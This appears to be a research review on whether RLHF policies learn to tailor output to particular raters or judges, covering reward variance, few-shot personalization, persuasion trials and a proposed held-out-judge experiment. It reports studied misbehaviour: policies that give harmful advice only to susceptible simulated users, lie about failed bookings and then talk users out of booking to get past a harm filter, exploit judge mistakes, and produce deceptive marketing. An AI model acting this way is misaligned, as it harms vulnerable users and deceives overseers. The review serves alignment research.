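The result depends heavily on β and on the starting policy. If the reference policy includes the feature in 1% of its responses, training with the first judge alone raises this to about 7%. With β at 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, so almost every response would have the feature.

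### A judge's temporary condition

A policy could learn a rater's mood or fatigue in the same way it learns a lasting taste. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a theory of how this might happen and a plan for testing it. The paper has no data from real raters, and its example values are illustrative.

Let p₀ be the probability that raters prefer response y1 under normal conditions. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain changes the probability by δ, the reward model learns from labels with an average probability of

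p₀ + fδ.

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a preference of 50% becomes 53%. In the Bradley-Terry model, this adds about 0.12 to the gap between the two scores. The odds that the policy writes y1 rather than y2 then rise by a factor of exp(0.12/β), which is 1.3 for β = 0.5 and 3.3 for β = 0.1.

More labels don't remove this shift, even if raters judge independently, because strain moves their choices in the same direction. Shared working conditions also make raters' errors similar, which doesn't change the average shift but makes it harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

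Relying on a single judge can increase the shift. If that judge is under strain for every label, f is 1 and the preference rises from 50% to 65%. With β at 0.5, the odds are about 3.4 to 1 instead of 1.3 to 1. A passing mood would matter less over months of judging, since it affects only some of the labels. But in few-shot adaptation, all ten comparisons might come from one sitting, and the fitted weights would reflect the rater's preferences on that day.

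Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters increasingly favor responses that offer immediate, unconditional validation. The evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mostly from content moderation, where workers view violent and abusive material. No one has tested whether similar strain affects people who compare chatbot responses, or whether it changes their choices.

### Reasons a policy may adapt slowly

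The formula for the best policy doesn't specify how long training takes to reach that policy. A policy lacks some of what makes few-shot adaptation fast. Without rater labels, it can't group verdicts by rater, and opposite tastes cancel out, as they did in the example without a cue.

Each verdict also carries little information. Thinking Machines argue that a policy learns roughly the same number of bits from each response it writes, regardless of length. In supervised training, the model predicts each word piece of a given text, so longer texts provide proportionally more information. If a judge gives a 500-word answer 7 out of 10, the score doesn't show whether the tone, the structure or a single fact earned it.

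A policy also gets scores only for the responses it writes. PReF can construct two responses that differ in exactly the quality for which its estimate of the rater's preferences is uncertain, but in ordinary reinforcement learning the policy must produce that quality before it can be scored. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), where one fixed language model judge scored 76,800 samples per run, when exploitation began depended on how often the starting policy already produced the exploited pattern. In a run of that length, a feature that occurs once in 100,000 responses has almost an even chance of never appearing.

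Rare features are slow to spread even when they do appear. Take a policy that decides only whether to include a feature worth one point, and let p be the probability that it does. The gradient of the expected reward, with respect to the feature's log odds, is

p(1 − p).

The gradient factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01. Without a KL penalty, a policy that follows this gradient takes about eight times as long to reach even odds if it starts at 1% rather than 10%, and about 76 times as long if it starts at 0.1% rather than 10%.

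Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, that learning must be slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. They measure the spread of these scores by the reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. As the variance V falls, the minimum training time grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer.

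A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy slowly, because the gaps between its scores are too small. Razin and colleagues built such a model by taking the reward model that stood in for human preferences and shrinking the differences between its scores. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with this model and with each of five ordinary reward models. The perfectly accurate model's scores had a variance of 0.11, and it improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. One of those had a variance of 0.63 and was 66% accurate on the policy's own responses.

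After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in the training reward had a correlation of 0.98 with reward variance and −0.76 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is based on only a handful of reward models and partly reflects the deliberately flattened one. The experiment still shows that accuracy alone can't determine how fast a policy learns. The same reward model can also suit one policy and not another, since reward variance depends on what the policy writes. For example, a reward model that favors humor provides almost no signal about humor to a policy that never jokes.

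The variance within each prompt matters most for GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. If they all get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, so *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) assesses judges partly by how many groups of responses provide a learning signal. If 1% of responses have a feature, only about 8% of groups of eight contain it.

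### Reasons a policy may adapt quickly

The large number of scores can make up for how little information each one provides. Suppose a judge's quirk adds 0.2 standard deviations to the score of any response with a certain feature. If half the responses have the feature, about 400 scores are enough to estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.1. A training step with 32 prompts and eight responses to each produces 256 scores, so two steps would be enough. If only 1% of responses have the feature, the same precision requires about 10,000 scores, or 40 steps. Gradient updates use this evidence less efficiently than a statistician would, but the calculation shows that a lack of information need not be the main obstacle.

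The policy also doesn't have to learn everything the judge values. Learning whether a judge prefers long or short answers takes only one bit. If each of the 320,000 scores in the math experiment had come from a judge and carried one bit, and only one bit in 1,000 concerned the judge's personal tastes, the scores would still carry 320 bits about those tastes.

Pretraining has already taught language models to write long, short, friendly or formal answers, so training only has to make one of these styles more common. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author calls speculative, argues that rewards provide few bits of information, but that these bits are specifically about the desired behavior. This would explain why reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten steps when the desired behavior is already close to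 the model's own.

At 256 responses per step, ten steps involve 2,560 verdicts, far more than any few-shot method in the literature uses. A policy can therefore adapt in few training steps and still need many more labels than a personalized reward model.

Experiments with fixed language model judges also show that fast and slow phases can occur in the same run. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), every policy eventually got almost the highest possible score from its training judge. When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the policies' scores from a stronger outside judge rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and much faster afterward.

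A policy's early improvement may not come from adapting to its judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compares training on a judge's verdicts with training on correct answers and reports an early rise with both. A similar control would help here, such as training one policy on a single judge and another on a pool of judges, then measuring how much further the first moves toward the single judge's tastes.

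### How weakly ranking accuracy predicts behavior

Few-shot studies mostly report how accurately a reward model ranks finished responses. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether this accuracy predicts what happens when the reward model guides a policy's writing. They did not train a policy for each person, which they consider too expensive to do for many users. Instead they used reward-guided decoding, which chooses each word piece v by the score

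log π(v | x, text so far) + λ r(v | x, text so far).

The first part is the policy's own log probability, the second is the personalized reward, and λ sets how much the reward counts. The policy's weights don't change.

Rezk and colleagues define policy accuracy as the share of held-out comparisons in which the response the rater chose has the higher combined score, summed over the whole response. On Reddit TL;DR, they trained on ten raters with about 2,100 comparisons each and adapted to 31 new raters with 100 comparisons each. The table shows accuracy for the new raters with the smallest and largest policies. MPU is a simple baseline with a small network for each rater.

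| Reward model | Reward model accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M | Policy accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 73.7% | 58.8% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| None | – | 62.0% | 64.6% |

LoRe kept nearly all its accuracy, while every other reward model in the table made the policy rank less accurately than it did with no reward. Rezk and colleagues summarize the link between reward model quality and policy accuracy with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two measures rank the methods identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Across the three policy sizes, τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.31. When two methods are compared, the one with the better reward model also has the better policy accuracy only about 54% of the time at a τ of 0.08, and about 66% at 0.31.

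On PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29 for policies with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. VPL's reward model was almost ten points less accurate than the pooled one, but the two had about the same policy accuracy. These figures are imprecise because they cover about eight methods and use only one test comparison for each of 139 people. On the full test set, the pooled reward model was still the most accurate, at 64.5%, against 62.7% for PReF, the best personalized method.

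Ranking responses and writing them are different tasks, so Rezk and colleagues also built Pref-LaMP, a dataset of researchers' abstracts and titles. For each abstract, the researcher's own title is the preferred response and the title of a similar paper is the rejected one. The policy writes a title, and Rezk and colleagues compare it with the real one using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share.

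With a 1.5B policy, the pooled reward model, LoRe and an averaged version of MPU all scored 45.47 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, although their reward models' accuracies were 85.0%, 65.6% and 67.3%, respectively. Across methods and policy sizes, Kendall's τ between reward model accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative, from −0.11 to −0.15.

The scores are identical to two decimal places, which suggests that these rewards rarely changed which words the policy chose. If so, the result shows that this decoding method failed to use the rewards, and it is weak evidence of what training on them would do. The test also measures personal taste only indirectly, because a model can often pick the right title by checking which one fits the abstract, without knowing anything about the author. This probably explains the pooled model's 85%.

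Rezk and colleagues ran a test that is closer to the situation of a policy under a recurring judge. They had each reward model compare the text it had guided with the policy's unguided text. The pooled model rated its own guided text higher in 99.9% of cases at every policy size, even though ROUGE-1 improved by at most 1.6 points. Guided text can therefore win almost every comparison made by the model that guides it while barely moving closer to what the person would write.

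Reward-guided decoding is difficult for a reward model because the model has to score unfinished text. Rezk and colleagues had to modify PReF to score such text, and they report that some published code did not reproduce its original results. A reward model that performs badly in guided decoding could still work well for best-of-n selection, where Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

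Studies that trained the policy's weights found somewhat more favorable results. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with P-GenRM and reported a gain that was statistically significant over five runs. Ma and colleagues found a weak relationship between reward model accuracy and policy quality, which was slightly stronger after PPO than with best-of-16 selection.

### Where few-shot label counts apply

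The number of comparisons a reward model needs is almost no help in predicting how many training steps it takes to change a policy's weights. That depends on the learning rate, the KL penalty, how often the policy already shows the feature the judge prefers, and how widely the judge's scores vary. Few-shot studies do help show whether a judge has distinct tastes that the policy could learn. The small gains from personalizing to real people suggest that a policy trained by one typical person might differ little from one trained by many, or that the difference would take many labels to appear. A language model judge that applies the same rule every time is more like a simulated rater, so a policy is more likely to adapt to it quickly.

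The label counts indicate how much evidence it takes to learn a judge's tastes when someone has already sorted the verdicts by judge. A policy relying on cues would have to do that sorting itself, from whatever its prompts reveal, and only experiments on targeting can show whether it does.

The label counts apply most directly when a policy is given a rater's past verdicts, because it then has the same evidence as a few-shot reward model. FSPO needed eight comparisons from a simulated rater to outperform a pooled policy. On Pref-LaMP, Rezk and colleagues put eight of an author's earlier examples in the prompt of an ordinary 7B policy. ROUGE-1 was 47.4 with random examples and 48.9 with examples on similar subjects, compared with 46.0 for the best reward-guided method and 45.5 with no personalization. With a 0.5B policy, both kinds of examples lowered the score, so this adaptation seems to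 need a capable model. An author's earlier titles also supply vocabulary from the author's field. A test with another author's titles on the same subject would show how much of the gain reflects personal style.

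## Experiments in which models tailor output to a particular judge

A policy that receives no rater labels can tell its judges apart only by cues in its prompts. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on user ratings can teach a policy to use such cues. The policy learned to give harmful advice to users who rewarded such advice and sound advice to everyone else, even when the first group were only 2% of users. The users were simulated, and the cues revealed a user's type rather than their individual identity.

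### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

In the experiment with the 2% group, called therapy-talk, a user tells a chatbot about a problem such as gambling, smoking or overspending and rates its one reply. Susceptible users, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", give high ratings to replies that encourage the habit. The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose earlier safety training kept it from giving such replies at the start. Training repeated four steps:

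1. The policy answered 160 new starting situations per environment, once each.
2. Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The score was the average over its probabilities, so 60% on a rating of 8 and 40% on a 9 gave 8.4.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, which makes ten of each out of 160.
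4. The policy trained once on these examples with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which makes approved replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. Unlike DPO, KTO doesn't need two replies to the same prompt.

Williams and colleagues trained until the ratings stopped rising. They don't give the total number of iterations, but harmful behavior appeared within "just a few". They had 3,200 starting situations for each topic and type of user and never used one twice, so if the 160 situations per iteration were for a single topic, training could have lasted at most about 20 iterations. Twenty iterations would have produced 3,200 ratings per topic, of which 400 would have become training examples. With 2% of users susceptible, about 64 of the ratings per topic would have come from them, or about 770 across all 12 topics.

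Training only on the extremes may explain why such a small group had so much influence. When 2% of users are susceptible, about three of every 160 conversations involve one. If all three conversations received top ratings, they would make up three of the ten positive examples, 15 times their share of all conversations.

The effect showed little sign of weakening as the susceptible group shrank. It was also hard to detect, since with 2% of users susceptible, the trained policy scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. In the broader experiments, where every user gave exploitable ratings, three Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behavior.

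Adding a second judge did not reliably prevent the problem. In another environment, users asked the chatbot to book tickets but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and the chatbot learned to claim success. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which satisfied the users and got past the filter.

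### Cues for a type of user

Each therapy-talk user had a different name, history and problem, and none appeared again. The policy could recognize susceptible users because notes in its prompt described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues varied these descriptions in follow-up experiments with equal numbers of susceptible and other users.

| Difference between the two types of user | Result |
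|---|---|
| Favorite color, red or blue | Harmful behavior appeared faster than with the original notes |
| Wording of the message, fairly obvious | Also faster |
| Wording of the message, hard to tell | The policy struggled after one message but not after two |
| None in the opening message | Harmful replies to 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others |

The color experiment is the most relevant to individual judges. Pretraining gives the policy no reason to associate liking red with wanting encouragement to gamble, so it must have learned the connection from the ratings. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have slowed learning by making the policy more careful. In the last experiment, the policy had to infer whether the user was susceptible from the user's later messages. If a harmful reply counts as a guess that the user is susceptible, the policy guessed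 correctly 77.5% of the time.

An arbitrary rater ID could work like a favorite color, but the policy would have to learn a separate connection for every rater. Each rating adds evidence about half the population when there are two colors, but about only one of the 1,000 raters when there are 1,000 IDs and no similarities between raters.

The therapy-talk policy did face recurring judges in one sense, since a single language model supplied all the ratings under two sets of instructions. The policy also started from that model, which may have made it easier for the policy to find replies the judge would rate highly. The experiment doesn't show how fast a policy would adapt to an unfamiliar judge.

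Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that annotators share. Annotators who chat with the model themselves, as PRISM participants did, are an exception because their messages could reveal something about them.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained policy write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and only occasionally included openly harmful motives. A developer who searched it for a plan to win high ratings would usually not have found one, though written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer.

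### Later work on user feedback

No one seems to have independently replicated the 2% result or tested it with real users. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) addresses the related problem of measuring and detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable users. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding answers. That study concerns weaknesses common to many evaluators and doesn't test whether a model treats individual evaluators differently.

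Policies can also adapt to an audience as a whole. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Even with instructions to stay truthful, the models produced 14.0% more deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3% increase in sales, and 22.3% more disinformation alongside a 4.9% gain in vote share. A small rise in approval can therefore hide a large change in what a policy writes.

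Malicious feedback can also change a policy for all users. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of such feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model spread incorrect information. This feedback deliberately promotes particular content, so it is probably a clearer signal than a typical rater's tastes.

### Recognizing authors

Older experiments tested whether a model can tell people apart by their writing. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets of examples written by crowdworkers. They trained BERT to predict which of a dataset's five most productive authors wrote an example, or whether someone else did. They report an F1 score for each author, which is high only if the model finds most of that author's examples and rarely attributes other people's examples to them.

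For CommonsenseQA, a set of 11,096 multiple-choice questions, F1 for recognizing an example's author was between 0.76 and 0.91. For MNLI, where authors wrote a sentence that followed from, contradicted or was neutral toward a given one, F1 was below 0.5. One MNLI author had written more than 38,000 examples, or 9.6% of the dataset, so having many examples from an author does not guarantee recognition.

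Adding the author's ID to the text also raised BERT's accuracy on the original tasks, from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could be due to chance. Deng and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding rater IDs to the text usually lowered accuracy.

Geva and colleagues then removed one author's examples from training and added back 10% to 30% of them. On CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, adding them back raised accuracy on the author's other examples by 10 to 20 points. For these authors, 10% was roughly 35 to 190 examples, so BERT needed more than a handful even though it had the full text of what the person had written.

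Recognizing a judge is harder than recognizing an author because a judge leaves much less evidence. An author chooses the topic, vocabulary and sentence structure, and each of these can help identify the author. A judge who picks one of two answers written by a language model provides at most one bit of information, and thousands of people might have made the same choice. A policy could identify such a judge only from several verdicts that it knew came from one person, or from something else the judge had written. Even then, it would have to learn what the judge likes. An author's wording, by contrast, can correlate with particular correct answers, so recognizing the author can help with the task directly.

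### Debaters who know the judge's persona

A model that is given a description of its judge doesn't have to work out who is judging it. In AI debate, a proposed way to supervise very capable models, two models defend opposite answers and a judge picks the more convincing one. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether describing the judge to a model affects which side it chooses to defend.

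They first asked four language models to take positions on 300 subjective questions, such as whether a scientist should continue with a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's position survived rewording. They then told each model to convince a judge whose persona conflicted with its earlier position, and let it choose which side to defend. One judge was a vindictive person inclined toward vigilante justice.

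The models switched sides much more often when the prompt described the judge than when it did not (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often without an opponent, while GPT-4o and o3 switched more often with one. The models had not been trained against these judges, so a description of the judge and an instruction to persuade were enough to change which side they chose.

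The experiment doesn't show that switching positions helps debaters win. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received the persona and had instructions to be objective. The debaters were more persuasive when they defended their original positions, so switching may have reduced their chances.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested whether debate helps a judge reach the truth. Two copies of GPT-4o debated whether a claim about COVID-19 was true, and a third judged the debate using a persona that combined the demographics and COVID-19 beliefs of a participant in the paper's study of human judges. Judges were correct on 78.5% of the claims when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't.

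This difference of 1.2 points could easily be chance. If each condition had 448 debates, as in the human study, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points. Accuracy is also a weak measure of tailoring, because both debaters knew the persona. If both became more persuasive to that judge by the same amount, accuracy could stay the same. A better test would be to give the persona to only one debater and measure how often that debater won.

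### Persuading people with and without their personal information

Randomized trials with real people also give the model a description of each person, usually of their demographics or values, and measure whether the model persuades them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed this research and found only one study that explicitly personalized the messages.

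The most cited result comes from debates run by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports 81.2% higher odds of persuasion, equivalent to going from a 50% chance to 64%. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), the comparison was with human debaters, so the figure combines the benefit of personal information with any advantage GPT-4 already had over people. *Successive Training Stages* instead treats it as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

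*Tailored Truths* (2025) summarizes two other trials with conflicting results. Tappin and colleagues chose political messages to suit a few demographic traits and found this 70% more effective than showing everyone the best message. The absolute gain could still be small, for example if opinion shifted by 3.4 points instead of 2. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages with and without personal information and found no difference in persuasiveness.

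In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 participants and 707 political issues. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompting up to 27%. They conclude that these methods are likely to matter more than personalization or larger models.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tests charity appeals with a control that most such trials lack, mismatched messages personalized to the wrong kind of recipient. Correctly personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. In both studies, mismatched messages did worse than either of the other kinds. Comparing personalized messages only with mismatched ones would therefore exaggerate the benefit of personalization.

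These trials test tailoring to a single description of a person, often just demographics, which is much less informative than the person's past choices. In the jury learning experiments, for example, knowing a rater's ID reduced prediction error far more than knowing their demographic traits. The trials also measure an outcome other than a rater's approval. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. A policy could learn to write answers a judge likes without getting better at changing the judge's mind.

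### Models that receive only verdicts

Shen and colleagues come closest to comparing a model's own judge with another judge. Their method, BPM, receives a simulated rater's comparisons but no description of the rater. They fitted one model to 500 comparisons by a judge with a librarian persona and another to 500 by a judge with a literary persona. When the paired texts were similar in length, the librarian judge preferred the librarian model's text in 54 of 55 decided comparisons, while the literary judge preferred it in only 5 of 49. When they also matched the texts for reading difficulty, the counts were 33 of 33 and 3 of 34.

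The two personas therefore differed in more than their preferences for length and simple language. But BPM merges copies of a model that were already fine-tuned for particular rewards, so it used the 500 comparisons only to set the mixing proportions. A policy that learns from scores on its own answers has to learn the preferred style from those scores.

Math experiments give a rough idea of how many scores it can take for a model to learn to tailor its output to a judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* paired small policies with language models that judged whether answers were correct. Depending on the pairing, it took about 13 to 49 training steps, or roughly 800 to 3,200 scored answers, for the share of wrong answers the judge accepted to rise 30% of the way from its starting level to 100%. However, these policies were exploiting a judge's mistakes, and the study compared the judge's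 verdicts with the correct answers, not with other judges' verdicts.

A model can also adapt to verdicts it can see, without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a language model revised essays using scores and written comments from a second copy of itself. After each revision, the researchers compared those scores with ratings from humans, who served as the outside judge, and counted a significant divergence as reward hacking. The written comments, however, gave the model much more information than a verdict alone would.

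The table sorts the main results by what the model received.

| Model received | Study | Judge or audience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Carro and colleagues | Stated persona that the judge didn't hold | More switching to the persona's likely side |
| Description | Rahman and colleagues | Language model with a persona | No clear change in the judge's accuracy |
| Description | *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Real people | More donations than generic messages in one of two studies |
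| Description | Hackenburg and colleagues | Real people | Less important than training and prompting |
| Cue and ratings | Williams and colleagues | Simulated users of two types | Harmful advice only to the type that rewarded it |
| Verdicts only | Shen and colleagues | Simulated raters | Strong preference for a rater's own model |
| Verdicts only | *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* | Language models checking math | More wrong answers accepted |

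The trials with real people are all in the description group. The experiments with cues or bare verdicts all used simulated judges, though they are closer to how a policy would adapt to a recurring judge during training.

### An experiment with held-out judges

No published study seems to plot how much more a policy pleases its training judge than other judges as the number of verdicts grows. Some studies measure part of this. For example, *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) reports how often a user prefers the selected responses after answering different numbers of questions. A full test would also show how other users judge the same responses.

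One could use eight language model judges, each with fixed instructions that describe its tastes, and train a separate policy with each judge from the same starting point. The prompts would not mention the judge. After n verdicts, all eight judges would compare each policy's answers with the starting policy's. Let W_jk(n) be the win rate that judge k gives the policy trained by judge j. The advantage with the training judge is

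A(n) = average of W_jj(n) − average of W_jk(n) over all pairs with k ≠ j.

Suppose there are only two judges and n is 1,000.

| Policy | Win rate from judge 1 | Win rate from judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by judge 1 | 70% | 58% |
| Trained by judge 2 | 60% | 72% |

The average is 71% with the training judge and 59% with the other judge, so A is 12 points. If judge 2 gave both policies 5 points more, each average would rise by 2.5 points and A would still be 12. Improvements that raise all judges' scores equally cancel in the same way.

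The held-out judges must differ enough from the training judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, policies learned to produce adversarial outputs that also scored highly on benchmarks with other judges. If every judge has the same weakness, A stays near zero even when the policies exploit their training judges. The judges should come from several model families, and people should check a sample of the answers.

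To separate a persona's tastes from the quirks of the model playing it, *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) used a second model to play each simulated student. Two choices sampled from the same judge model matched 70% or 72% of the time, depending on the model, while choices from the two different models matched 66% of the time. Most of the first model's preferences in a persona's role therefore carried over to the second.

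Three further comparisons would help explain the curve:

- **A pooled policy.** It would receive the same number of verdicts, drawn at random from all eight judges. Its win rates would show how much improvement doesn't depend on having a single judge.
- **A policy with judge labels.** It would train with all eight judges and see an arbitrary color for each. Swapping the colors at test time would show whether it uses them to tailor its answers.
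- **A reward model for each judge.** Fitted to the same verdicts as that judge's policy, it would show how many are enough to predict the judge's choices on new pairs.

The last comparison would directly test whether few-shot learning in reward models carries over to policies. If the reward model predicted a judge's choices well after 30 verdicts but A reached 5 points only after 3,000, the policy would need 100 times as many verdicts. Researchers would have to choose the required accuracy and the 5-point threshold in advance, since the ratio depends on both. They would also have to test several learning rates and KL penalties.

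Detecting a 5-percentage-point advantage with 80% probability would take about 1,570 comparisons by training judges and the same number by held-out judges, if win rates are near 50% and the comparisons are independent. Each policy would also need several training runs to show how much A varies by chance.

Human judges would make the result more convincing, but they could supply only the early part of the curve, because 1,000 verdicts at one minute each would take a person almost 17 hours. A human version of the experiment could collect a few hundred verdicts from each person and show some pairs twice, so that researchers could tell whether a policy failed to learn stable preferences or the person chose inconsistently.
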